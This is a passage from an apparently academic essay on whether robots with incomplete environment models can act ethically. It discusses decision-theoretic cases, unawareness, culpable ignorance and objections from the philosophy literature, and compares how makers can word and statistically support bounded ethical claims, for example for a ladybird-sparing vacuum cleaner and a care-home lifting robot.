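Success with hazards that nobody had demonstrated would be better evidence that general knowledge guides a robot's movements. Researchers could leave one of HazardArena's seven hazard categories out of the refusal training and then test the arm on it. If the arm refused instructions in that category almost as often as the others, its general knowledge would probably be the reason. Researchers could also test robots in homes that the developers had not chosen, using instructions that sound harmless but would have harmful side effects.

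On a less favourable reading, broad knowledge hides the unmodelled factors. Anyone can read LADYBIRD's few questions and notice that none is about poison, but a large VLA may contain billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read as a list of what the model represents. The vision-language model that detected every electrical hazard missed every threat to belongings. Nothing had indicated that it would, and Chen and colleagues discovered this only because they had included belongings in the test.

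This reading would gain support if independent tests kept finding failures that a model's other scores did not predict, if a robot often described a hazard correctly and then caused the harm anyway, or if a harmless change of wording made it obey a dangerous instruction. It would lose support if engineers could examine a model and reliably predict which hazards it would miss before any trials.

Both readings could be correct. Suppose a simple robot misses 1,000 kinds of hazard, but its engineers know about 900 of them and keep the robot away from those, leaving 100 without protection. A robot with broad knowledge might miss only 150 kinds, but if its engineers know about just 10, then 140 remain. The second robot misses far fewer kinds of hazard, but more of them could surprise its users. Which robot does more harm would depend on how often each hazard occurs and how serious it is, and none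 of these tests provides those figures for a real home.

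## Does acting ethically require a complete model?

Broad training may leave a robot with fewer gaps in its environment model, but some remain. A sceptic could argue that any gap rules out ethical action:

1. An agent acts ethically only if it takes account of every morally relevant fact about its situation.
2. A robot chooses its actions using an environment model, and no such model contains every morally relevant fact.
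3. Therefore, no robot can act ethically.

The qualification problem makes the second premise hard to deny for a robot that works in a home or on a street, so the argument depends on the first.

In 1949 Arthur Prior, the logician who founded tense logic, remarked that "our true present obligation could be automatically inferred" from complete knowledge of the situation and of the relevant moral rules, if anyone could ever attain it (quoted in Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015, *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*). Prior was writing about people, and his remark implies that complete knowledge would be enough to work out an obligation. It leaves open whether an agent needs complete knowledge to do the right thing.

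Taken literally, the first premise would mean that people can't act ethically either, so robots would have no special problem. A nurse who hands a patient a glass of water, for example, doesn't know the condition of every pipe the water came through. The sceptic could apply the premise only to robots, but would need to justify doing so. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm do think it reasonable to demand more of robots than of people, since people want their machines to be reliable. That supports a high standard of care, but not an impossible one.

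An act can also turn out well when the agent doesn't know the fact that matters most. In a case from *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, someone takes a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun. The candy contains a deadly poison that the thief doesn't know about, so the thief, though selfish, saves the baby's life.

### Right on the facts and right on the evidence

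The magazine uses this case to discuss the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in a world that matched what the available evidence gives the agent decisive reason to believe, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in a world that matched the agent's actual beliefs. Taking the candy is wrong given the thief's beliefs and evidence, but not given all the facts. If a kinder person reads a label saying that the candy is poisonous to infants but doesn't realize that it would poison the baby, letting the baby eat it is wrong given the evidence, but not given the person's beliefs.

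The best-known argument for judging acts by the evidence is an example Frank Jackson published in 1991, which Mason (2013) quotes in full in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

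Suppose that relief is worth 70, a cure 100 and death −1,000, and that Jill can treat the relief from drug A as certain.

| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The expected value of B is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450, and C's is the same. On her evidence, Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. She should prescribe B or C only if she is more than 97% sure that it is the cure.

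Some philosophers disagree. Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, insisted that the right choice is whatever would actually be best. Mason accepts that the example alone can't refute him, so she relies on a distinction between goodness and rightness. An outcome's goodness doesn't depend on who brings it about or what that agent knows. Rightness concerns what an agent ought to do, and the wide agreement about Jill suggests that rightness already includes how much risk to take. On Mason's view, a driverless car is right to slow beside a parked van without knowing what is behind it, even though there is usually no child there.

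Peter Graham defends the fact-relative view with a different case. You have promised Kenneth that you will turn on a light at 6 p.m., and all your evidence indicates that it isn't 6 yet. A friend who knows that it is 6 tells you that you are obliged to turn on the light, and Graham thinks the friend is right. Mason replies that the friend is in effect telling you that the friend's own evidence supports turning it on, which gives you a reason to ask about that evidence. Her reading also fits a robot that calls a remote worker for help, since the worker's answer is further evidence.

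A robot can act on its own model and still act wrongly in the evidence-relative sense. When Uber's car in Tempe drove on, its behaviour fitted its "beliefs", but its software had discarded the evidence that Elaine Herzberg was crossing. Driving on was wrong given the evidence available to the car. Mason recommends asking what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances. Such an agent is good enough at estimating probabilities and recognising the values at stake, but is not perfectly rational.

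That standard can be out of reach as well. Feldman argues that utilitarians who turn to expected utility because nobody can identify the best act face the same problem, since the new theory is impractical too. Stenseke's results on computational complexity suggest that robots face a similar difficulty. Mason discusses a variant of Jackson's case, adapted from the philosopher Holly Smith, in which Jill knows that a more reasonable doctor could work out from the same evidence which drug is safe. Jill can't, so she should still avoid the gamble. Mason concludes that people need a further sense of "ought" that takes account of an agent's actual limits. Engineers could use both senses, judging a robot's design by what a reasonable agent would do with the sensor data and giving the robot cautious rules for cases where it can't work that out in time.

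The evidence-relative approach also needs values that allow for a second best, and Mason points out that an absolute rule may not. Someone who must honour their parents may not know which of two acts would honour them and which would insult them terribly. The rule gives that person no basis for choosing a third act that is mildly disrespectful. She compares this with a sponge cake recipe, which may list brown sugar as a substitute for white but has no substitute for eggs. A robot whose only moral instruction is an absolute prohibition has the same difficulty whenever it is unsure which of its options break the prohibition.

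Probabilities and utilities may leave out something morally important even when they are accurate. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, imagines that someone steals Jill's watch in an office. Jill suspects the only African American among six people in the room because, in the example, African Americans commit 60% of crimes in her country. Heydari Fard regards the suspicion as rational in decision theory's narrow sense but morally blameworthy. The suspicion isn't clearly rational, because the statistic means little without the group's share of the population and has no particular connection with thefts in that office. But a security robot that follows people because of their ethnicity wrongs them even if its estimates are correct, and a calculation that counts only recovered watches would leave out that wrong.

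### Possibilities missing from the table

Jill's table has two columns, each for one way the world might be. Once she has the columns, she can use expected value to choose among the drugs, but not to work out whether the table needs a third column. If drug A kills anyone with a rare allergy that Jill has never heard of, her patient may die even though her arithmetic is correct.

Leonard Savage, who set out the standard theory of expected utility in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), held that it was properly valid only in small worlds, where a person can work out the consequences of every possible plan in advance. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Ken Binmore explains that Savage used two proverbs to draw the distinction. In a small world a person can always "look before you leap", but in a large world they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. Binmore argues that rational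 choice in large worlds needs something other than Savage's theory.

A small world can still be good enough for a particular decision. If the allergy has probability r, drug A is worth 70 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r, or 70 − 1,070r. If leaving John untreated is worth 0, drug A remains the best choice as long as r is below about 6.5%. Leaving out an allergy that affects one person in 10,000 therefore doesn't make Jill's decision worse. If the allergy affects one person in ten, the value of drug A falls to −37 and she should not treat him. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which the limited picture available to a decision-maker, whose awareness increases over time, is adequate for a given decision. An outsider who knows about the allergy can check whether r is below the 6.5% threshold, but Jill can't because she doesn't know the allergy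 is possible.

Economists call her condition unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person has thought of a possibility but doesn't know whether it is real. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that the standard models can't represent unawareness consistently. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) calls their result the strongest criticism to date of models like Savage's.

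In these models, Ω is the set of all possible states of the world, and an event E is a subset of them, such as the states in which there is poison on the floor. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred, and U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of E. If a robot is unaware of E, it is presumably also unaware of U(E), its own unawareness of the poison. An agent that is unaware of something doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it. Since the robot is unaware of U(E), it doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E).

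But no agent can know U(E), that it is unaware of an event E, because knowing this would involve thinking of E. "The robot doesn't know U(E)" is therefore true in every state. In a standard model an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so the robot knows that it doesn't know U(E). Knowing that would also involve thinking of E, which contradicts the robot's being unaware of E. An agent in such a model therefore can't be unaware of anything. Later economists have built models that avoid the contradiction.

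Hammond (2025) thinks that even models of unawareness usually assume too much, because they refer to a universal set of states that includes whatever the agent has missed. He studies decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model in full detail. This is probably more realistic for a home robot, since nobody has a full list of the states it might encounter.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) find it puzzling that people can learn to identify the situations in which surprises are more likely, even though they can't control which possibilities they are unaware of and each new one surprises them. Someone moving to a country they have never visited, for example, expects problems they can't yet name. In a separate paper, Steele and Stefánsson explain life-changing choices in the same way. A person who makes such a choice expects to become aware of possibilities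 they can't now describe, and isn't merely unsure which of several familiar outcomes will occur.

A robot could use this kind of expectation without solving the whole problem. Its engineers could program it to treat its first week in a new home, or the day after the furniture moves, as a time when its model is more likely to be missing something. It could then favor actions it can reverse, such as picking up a glass, over those it can't, such as giving a dose of medicine. Leaving a problem until it arises works well if the robot can still turn back at that point. An expected-value calculation over a fixed list can't determine how much benefit the robot should give up for reversibility, so that requires a separate judgement.

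### The duty to inquire

Even if an agent's evidence determines what it ought to do, ignorance does not excuse the agent when it should have found out more. For example, an engineer who never tests a robot near stairs has no evidence that it falls down them, but may still be at fault for not testing it there.

Jill's case shows when further inquiry is worthwhile. A perfect test for the cure would raise her expected value from 70 to 100, so it is worth running if its drawbacks total less than 30 in the same units. A test that is right 90% of the time is worthless to her. Following it would give 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is below 70, so she would still prescribe A. A test that is right 99% of the time would raise the expected value to 89, a gain of 19. A duty to inquire therefore depends on whether the answer could change the decision and on how serious the harm might be.

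"Culpable Ignorance" (Holly Smith, 1983) gives the standard analysis of failures to inquire. In one of its examples, a doctor harms a premature baby's eyes by giving too much oxygen, having failed to read a journal article that described the danger. Smith calls the failure to read the article the "benighting act" and separates it from the harmful act that the doctor later commits unknowingly. The decision to give the oxygen fits what the doctor believes at the time, but the earlier failure makes the doctor's ignorance culpable. Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the article.

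Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance traces back to a moment when someone knowingly did wrong, and such moments may be rare. A doctor who missed something by not reading a journal issue, for example, may not have realised that reading it was important, and on their view that ignorance is culpable only if it too results from an earlier fault. Many philosophers reply that carelessness can be blameworthy even when the careless person never noticed it. This is the more plausible position for people who take on a professional duty to look for dangers, as doctors do in keeping up with the journals and a robot's maker does in testing.

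A robot's benighting act, the earlier choice that leaves it ignorant, is usually made by a person long before the harm, when deciding which sensors to fit, which homes to include in a trial or which data the software should discard. The robot may respond sensibly to all the evidence it has, while its makers are at fault for how limited that evidence is. The robot can make some inquiries itself, but only when its model or one of its detectors triggers them, so its makers can't pass the whole duty to inquire on to it.

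### Do people recognise relevance in a way that robots cannot?

A sceptic who accepts all this could still argue that people's models are incomplete in a different way from robots' models. People can't list every possibility either, but they often notice an unlisted one when it appears. A cleaner who smelled insecticide would move the ladybird even if nobody had mentioned such a case.

Moral reasons seem to depend on this ability. The Philosophers' Magazine asks what you ought to do given only that a child is drowning in the pond in front of you. Jumping in seems obviously right, but two other children might be drowning in the pond behind you. Similarly, you ought normally to keep a promise, but it matters whether someone forced you to make it. The magazine infers that these facts alone can't settle what you ought to do, because there is always another relevant fact. That goes too far if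 the evidence includes a person's general experience, which makes it reasonable to assume that no other children are drowning nearby. The example does show how much of this experience people rely on without listing it.

Cognitive science often treats thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules that a programmer could write down. This approach has persistently failed to solve the frame problem, yet people manage to find what is relevant. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that this supports two claims about morality: that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures it, and that people can master it without such a set. Philosophers who doubt that morality rests on general principles are called particularists, and their opponents are called generalists.

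The second claim is stronger. Most people can't state a rule for when a promise stops binding them, but they recognise that a promise made at gunpoint is different. The first claim doesn't follow so easily. Speakers follow the grammar of their language without being able to state it, but linguists can still look for the rules. Similarly, there might be exceptionless moral principles that people never consult.

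If Horgan and Timmons are right, engineers shouldn't expect to finish a list of moral rules any more than a list of normal conditions. But their argument is against building a mind that chooses actions by applying a written list of moral principles, which a neural network does not do. Horgan had also argued, with John Tienson, that neural networks suggest how thinking could work without exceptionless rules. Horgan and Timmons's argument is therefore stronger against Arkin's governor than against a robot with a large learned model.

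Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take up the comparison with people directly. They discuss a moral Turing test, in which a machine passes if its moral conduct meets human standards, and a comparative version in which it has to do better than people. They propose a logic for the machine's reasoning in which time branches. Suppose a care robot can either leave a patient's pills by the bed or lock them away, and the patient may then sleep or get up. That gives four possible courses of events, which the robot has to evaluate by its moral rules. Let F(x)p mean that p will be true after x units of time, M that something is possible and O that it is obligatory. One candidate rule is:

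OF(x)p → MF(x)p

If the robot ought to bring something about, then doing so must be possible. This rule would keep the robot from deriving duties that are impossible according to its own model.

This logic doesn't give the robot a complete description, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm argue that nothing could, because complete knowledge of the facts and the moral rules would require a "God's eye view". Prior thought the idea of an act's "total consequences" made no sense, because what happens later depends on other people's free choices. If he was right, some of the knowledge that the sceptic's first premise requires doesn't exist. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm therefore propose building systems for a limited domain and region of space and time, and revising them when they fail. They add that people face the same limit, so it need not stop a machine from passing the test.

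Gerdes and Øhrstrøm still see a difference between people and machines. Their example is the film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a robot can save only one of two people from drowning. It saves a detective, Spooner, rather than a 12-year-old girl, because her chance of survival is lower. Spooner believes a human would have tried to save the girl. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm agree, drawing on the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup, who held that ethics begins with the trust one person places in another and requires each to act for the other's sake. They claim that every formal system of ethics will have unacceptable consequences in some situation, and that human ethics will "in principle, transcend any formal system".

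The film doesn't establish this. It gives Spooner a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%, so a robot that weighted her life a little over four times as heavily as his would have saved her. That choice is disputable, and some people would save Spooner instead. Adding this weight wouldn't refute Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, because they expect the new system to fail somewhere else. But every person's moral judgement also fails somewhere. To show that people differ in kind from machines, they would need to show that people can recognise and correct each of these failures while no machine could. They suggest adding components that let a machine learn from experience, which fits better with a difference of degree.

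Those who think humans and robots differ in kind can point out that a nurse has been ill, embarrassed and afraid, and looks at a patient's face without being told to. Dreyfus thought people find things relevant because they have bodies and needs and already live in the situation they are judging. Others, who see only a difference of degree, can cite McDermott's point that people also miss obvious consequences. They can add that large models now identify hazards from written descriptions. In the trials with dangerous instructions, however, robot arms learned to refuse only after researchers demonstrated refusal.

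For physical dangers, the evidence favours a difference of degree between humans and robots, because machines have improved with wider training. There is much less evidence about humiliation, betrayed trust and similar harms, which few tests cover. Researchers could learn more by placing human carers and robots in the same unfamiliar homes and comparing which unlisted problems each noticed. If robots missed fewer problems as their training broadened, across all types of harm, it would be harder to maintain that they differ from humans in kind. A difference of degree could still matter a great deal. If a carer misses one serious danger in 10,000 visits and a robot misses one in 100, they may have the same sort of limitation, but only the carer should be left alone with the patient.

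### Objections that a complete model would not answer

Some philosophers think that a robot could have a perfect model of its surroundings and still fail to act ethically. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue this about autonomous weapons in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). They doubt that anyone can codify moral judgement, but they object even to a weapon that always makes the choice a good soldier would make. They compare it with a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He may attack only legitimate targets, yet they think something is wrong with sending him. A machine has no such hatred, but they think it also fails to act for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

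The best reply judges the act separately from the agent. If a patient needs her pills within reach, moving them there is right whatever the robot's reasons. People also have a practical motive for caring about an agent's reasons. The racist soldier is dangerous because he would behave differently if he thought nobody was watching. Engineers can sometimes verify that a robot would behave the same way unobserved, by showing that its prediction of harm controls its choice. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, prefer this kind of check to judging a machine by its conduct alone, and want designers to make its decisions transparent and represent its norms explicitly.

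This reply doesn't give the robot a motive, and a motive can affect what an agent notices. Someone who cares about a patient keeps looking for other things that might hurt her, including things nobody has listed. A robot with a verified rule about pills won't do this unless its designers build in that tendency. In practice, the objection from reasons is therefore partly about the incomplete model. If the robot's model were complete, the objection would concern only how much credit the robot deserves.

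Robert Sparrow's objection in "Why machines cannot be moral" (2021) is about authority. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who has to answer it as themselves, and not just for anyone in similar circumstances. He also argues that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. For example, advice about whether to forgive a dying father carries weight when it comes from someone who has faced such a choice. A machine has no such life to speak from, so Sparrow thinks engineers could build only a shallow imitation of ethics. His earlier paper, *The Turing triage test*, separately argues that a machine would need a body and a face as expressive as a human's to count as a person.

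Sparrow's point is convincing about forgiveness, but much of ethics is less personal. Drivers follow a traffic light even though it has no experience of losing someone in a crash. LADYBIRD needs no authority to stop for an insect. A care robot might need authority to decide whether to tell a patient's daughter about his drinking, but its makers can leave that decision to a person. Sparrow's argument supports limiting which decisions people hand to robots, though it doesn't show that a robot acts badly when it keeps a corridor clear.

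Carissa Véliz argues in "Moral zombies" (2021) that acting ethically requires sentience, the capacity to feel. She compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. In her view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires having felt pain, so for a machine that feels nothing, values are only items on a list with numbers attached. Because a being that can't value anything can't act for moral reasons, Véliz concludes that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable.

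People with a rare condition that prevents them from feeling physical pain still understand that burning someone is wrong. Véliz could answer that they know other kinds of suffering, such as grief and fear, which no robot has felt. That reply would save her claim about understanding, and there is a good case that an entity that can't suffer or value anything can't be held to account. But a being can protect others from harm without understanding it as they do. A robot that feels nothing can still spare a patient pain by reliably taking its hand away when the patient winces. Véliz's argument does rule out holding the robot responsible if it fails to move its hand.

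## What ethical claims can be made for a robot with an incomplete model?

People who use a robot keep their own duties, even if nobody can hold the robot responsible. Under Hutler and colleagues' Partnership Principle, someone may use an autonomous robot for a task only if they know, or reasonably believe, that the robot will not violate their own moral, ethical or legal obligations in doing it. If Atticus's driverless car runs over Betty's foot, for example, he can't excuse himself by saying that its programmers gave it different principles from his.

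Few users can examine a robot's software, so what they can reasonably believe about it depends largely on what its maker tells them. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home whose robots help residents stand up, adapting their speed and pressure to each person. Philosophers and engineers have defended at least five positions on what a maker may claim about such a robot. The table gives an invented example of each.

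| Position | What the maker could say about the lifting robot |
|---|---|
| No moral competence | It has passed these safety tests. Staff decide whom it lifts and when. |
| Competence in one area | It makes acceptable decisions about how to lift residents who can stand with help. |
| Stated conditions | It lifts without injury if the floor is dry, the resident weighs less than 120 kg and nobody else is touching the robot. |
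| Monitored experiment | It has injured nobody in this home so far. We review every lift and will stop the trial after any injury. |
| Assurance argument | Using it in this home is ethically acceptable, for these reasons, on this evidence and under these assumptions. |

### Keeping the decisions with people

Amanda Sharkey, a robot ethicist, objects to calling machines ethical and wants developers to aim for safe machines instead. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) agree and propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They point out that people put guards on lawnmowers and keep chainsaws out of daycare centres, and that nobody suggests giving either machine moral reasoning. They also think the word "moral" invites users to believe a robot cares about them.

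A machine can work where lives are at stake without having a moral role. Corti, for example, is a program that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's breathing and speech. It passes the result to the operator, who decides what to do.

This division of labour is harder to maintain when the machine acts. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a home robot should fetch an elderly owner a fourth glass of wine, to show how unclear it can be what counts as misusing a robot. But the robot will either fetch the wine or not, and a maker who programs it to obey every such request has decided in advance for all its customers. They can't learn about that decision from a description of the robot as "safe".

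A defender of the position can reply that the choice at least belongs to identifiable people. The maker can say "we programmed it to bring whatever the owner asks for" without crediting the robot with any judgement, and the owner still decides how much to drink. That description is honest and includes everything the buyer needs to know about who chose.

Part of the dispute is about words. Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), a group of machine ethicists that includes Winfield, responded to the critique. They count a machine designed to avoid unethical consequences as an artificial moral agent, so many robots that Sharkey would call safe already qualify. Changing the label also does little about the incomplete model. Uber's test car was unsafe in Tempe for reasons unrelated to its label, and a claim that a robot is safe depends on normal conditions just as much as a claim that it is ethical.

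### Claiming competence in one area

Moor would let a maker go further and claim that a robot is ethically competent, one area at a time. He proposes gathering evidence as people do for a human decision-maker, by comparing the robot's decisions with those of humans or by asking the robot to justify its decisions. He prefers justifications because people often disagree about the right decision. If the robot's justifications are at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, he considers its competence "inductively established for that area of ethical decision-making".

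One of Susan and Michael Anderson's early programs dealt only with whether a care worker should accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment or try to change the patient's mind. It learned a principle for when to challenge the patient from cases that people had already judged. The decision must be less than fully autonomous, and accepting it must either involve some harm or forgo a great benefit. Nobody could infer from this how the program would handle a quarrel between two patients, but the dilemma was narrow enough for the Andersons to test the program thoroughly.

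Moor distinguishes between whether a robot can make a decision well and whether people should let it. Even if a robot is good at deciding what someone should have for her next meal, she may want to decide for herself. He thinks people might be wise to let the robot decide in other cases. The human relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina was dangerously incompetent, and a robot that tracked supplies and needs might have distributed help more fairly.

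The trouble with this position is that a name like "disaster relief" marks out an area for people, who share a rough idea of what belongs in it. A learner driver who passes a test in dry weather has shown some general understanding that also applies on a wet day. An examiner learns much less from giving a robot the same test, because the robot may have passed by relying on something that rain removes.

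A robot's justifications are also weaker evidence than they were in 2009, because a large language model can write a persuasive justification whether or not the stated reasons influenced the robot's movements.

Moor could answer that he asked only for inductive evidence, which can always prove misleading, and that people license pilots and surgeons on the same basis. This answer works if the maker tests the robot's conduct as well as its explanations, and lets outsiders choose the test cases. The evidence then supports a claim about the kinds of case tested, which may cover much less than the area's name suggests.

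### Stating the assumed conditions

A maker can describe a robot's circumstances directly instead of relying on names for them. Tamburrini's analysis of normal conditions suggests that anyone who says a robot will act in a morally acceptable way should state what they have assumed about its surroundings.

Nobody can list every condition, and a long list can protect the maker from complaints while doing little for the resident in the chair. A maker whose manual names 60 conditions can usually find one that the owner broke.

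The conditions attached to an ethical claim about a robot should be ones that the people using it can check and maintain. Care staff can see that the floor is dry, but they can't stop a neighbour from making noise. A maker who says its lifting robot works properly only in quiet is therefore admitting that the robot is unsuitable for most care homes. The robot can check some conditions itself, such as the resident's weight, and the maker can say which ones. A condition that neither the staff nor the robot can check should count against the product, and the buyer should see it before paying.

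### Treating deployment as an experiment

Some conditions become known only once the robot is operating. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, calls this severe uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that is hard to express even as a probability. Her main case is a team of robots that searches a building for victims after a gas leak. The robots can be configured to sense and communicate over long distances but move slowly, or to move faster with a shorter range. Before the robots enter the building, nobody can currently tell rescuers which configuration will find the victims sooner.

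Schiaffonati thinks engineers should accept that they are experimenting when they put robots with incomplete models to work. An explorative experiment, in her sense, tests whether a device does what its designers built it for, without laboratory controls. The designers are often the testers, so they are not independent of the result. They also can't decide at the start which factors to hold fixed, because they learn which ones matter as they go. A maker who takes this view presents every claim about the robot as a provisional finding.

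Because experiments on people need rules, Schiaffonati adopts the 16 conditions that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2016 for introducing a technology with which people have little operating experience. They include monitoring, a willingness to stop, gradual expansion and compensation for irreversible harm. For the rescue robots, she suggests starting in small buildings without victims, covering the robots in soft material and fitting them with a large red stop button.

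Consent is the main difficulty, because someone lying under rubble can't read an information sheet. Schiaffonati's partial answers are lights and sounds that make the robot noticeable, approval by a democratically legitimate body, help from former victims in planning the experiments, and a right for any conscious victim to refuse to be carried. Lights and sounds inform people but don't give them a chance to consent. Approval by a public body is a better substitute, but a majority could use it to impose risks on a few. Van de Poel therefore also requires that the people exposed to the risks can influence the experiment.

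The same objection is stronger on ordinary streets. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests, and no emergency made it impossible to ask the residents of Tempe. A company could also use the word "experiment" to excuse each accident as something it learned from.

Schiaffonati's framework sets conditions that restrict which experiments may go ahead. One is that there must be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. Uber could probably have found out on a closed track, with a dummy and a bicycle, that its software kept changing its classification of someone crossing the road, so under this condition it should not have been finding that out in public. Refusing to call the deployment an experiment would not have made Herzberg safer, since deploying a robot with an incomplete model tests that model on whoever is nearby. But the promise to stop an experiment has little value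 unless someone decides in advance what result will end it and has the power to end it.

### Building an assurance argument

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) want a maker to defend the whole decision to use a robot. They start from the assurance case, a structured argument that safety engineers write to show that a system will be acceptably safe in a particular setting. The engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and write down their assumptions.

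The proposal replaces "acceptably safe" with "ethically acceptable". Porter and colleagues define the use of a system as ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to that use in the intended setting. The smaller claims come from four principles of medical ethics, and a fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four.

For the lifting robot, the argument might look like this:

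| Principle | Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence (doing good) | Residents can get up when they want to | Records of waiting times before and after |
| Non-maleficence (no unjustified harm) | The robot can't pull hard enough to injure a frail person | Measurements of force in every mode |
| Respect for autonomy | Any resident can ask for a human helper instead | Staff rota, interviews with residents |
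| Justice | The residents who bear the risk also get the benefit | Comparison of residents' gains with savings on wages |

If the home has cut its night staff, an outsider can see from the rota that no human helper is available at 3 a.m. and identify where the argument fails. A general statement that the robot respects residents would have hidden this flaw.

The definition also excludes some deployments with good average safety records. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, which was a reasonable objection by people the service affected. By this standard, using the cars at those hours was not ethically acceptable, however few crashes they had elsewhere.

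Still, the maker usually writes the case and knows what conclusion it wants. A tidy diagram may also make an argument look more complete than it is. Porter and colleagues respond that their pattern is a framework for human judgement, and warn against working through it mechanically. They also want the people affected to help fill in and check each case. A resident might ask about noise or who can see the robot's video, but somebody still has to decide which objections are reasonable.

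A maker can combine most of these positions, because an assurance argument can include a limited area of use, a list of conditions and the results of a monitored trial. Sharkey, van Wynsberghe and Robbins would also accept much of the content, as long as nobody claimed that the robot itself was ethical.

### Two claims for LADYBIRD

LADYBIRD, Bendel's design for a vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, shows why an ethical claim needs details. Suppose its maker said only that "LADYBIRD is an ethical vacuum cleaner that protects animals." An owner couldn't tell what would count against this claim. If the machine killed a spider, the maker could always answer that spiders are not among the animals it should protect.

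In the bounded version below, the figures are invented and the maker has built the machine with full image recognition.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | LADYBIRD stops before its nozzle reaches an adult ladybird in at least 99% of encounters. |
| Conditions | The floor is hard and dry, the room light is on, the owner has cleaned the camera within the past week and the insect is in the open. |
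| Evidence | One trial in each of 300 homes, between May and August, with no failures. |
| Moral choice | The designers decided that sparing a ladybird is worth an interruption. They decided not to protect spiders, woodlice or flies. |
| Known omissions | Larvae, insects under rug fringes, poison on the floor, and anything that happens to the insect after the machine stops. |
| Withdrawal | The maker withdraws the claim if further trials no longer support 99%, if it changes the camera or the software without repeating the trials, or if an owner reports a serious kind of harm that is not on the list. |

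The bounded claim does not use the word "ethical". Buyers who care about insects can judge the design from the row on the moral choice, and those who care about spiders can choose a different product. An owner who has just put down insecticide can see from the row on omissions that she needs to pick up the ladybird herself.

No such row is complete, so the maker also has to promise to act on reports of unlisted harms and give owners a way to send those reports.

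### What a run of successes supports

The figure of 99% in the claim comes from the number of trials. If LADYBIRD fails in a proportion p of encounters, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, often called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. With 300 trials the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so the maker may claim a success rate of at most 99%.

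A failure in later trials does not necessarily invalidate the claim. If one of the next 300 trials fails, the corresponding bound is about 4.7/600, or 0.8%, and the maker can still claim 99%. If two fail, the bound rises to about 6.3/600, just over 1%, and the maker would have to withdraw the claim or lower the figure.

By the same rule, a perfect record may prove little when the harm is serious. After 1,000 lifts without an injury, the maker of a lifting robot can claim an injury rate below 0.3%. In a care home that does 40 lifts a day, or 14,600 a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean about 44 injuries a year. To support a claim of fewer than one injury a year in that home, the maker would need about 44,000 lifts without an injury.

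Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

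The rule requires independent trials. If the maker of LADYBIRD had run ten trials in each of 30 homes, it would also have had 300 successes. But suppose the result depends mainly on the home, for instance on the colour of the floor. The ten trials in a home would then nearly always give the same result, and the maker would in effect have only 30 independent results. It could claim only that LADYBIRD fails in fewer than about 10% of homes.

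The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the trials. More summer trials would lower it without showing how the machine handles the ladybirds that come indoors in autumn. Strictly, a software update that affects how the machine recognises insects also resets n to zero, unless the maker can show that the old results still apply.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. If a trial records only whether the nozzle reached the insect, spraying a ladybird with insecticide would count as a success.

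### Who answers for an unforeseen harm?

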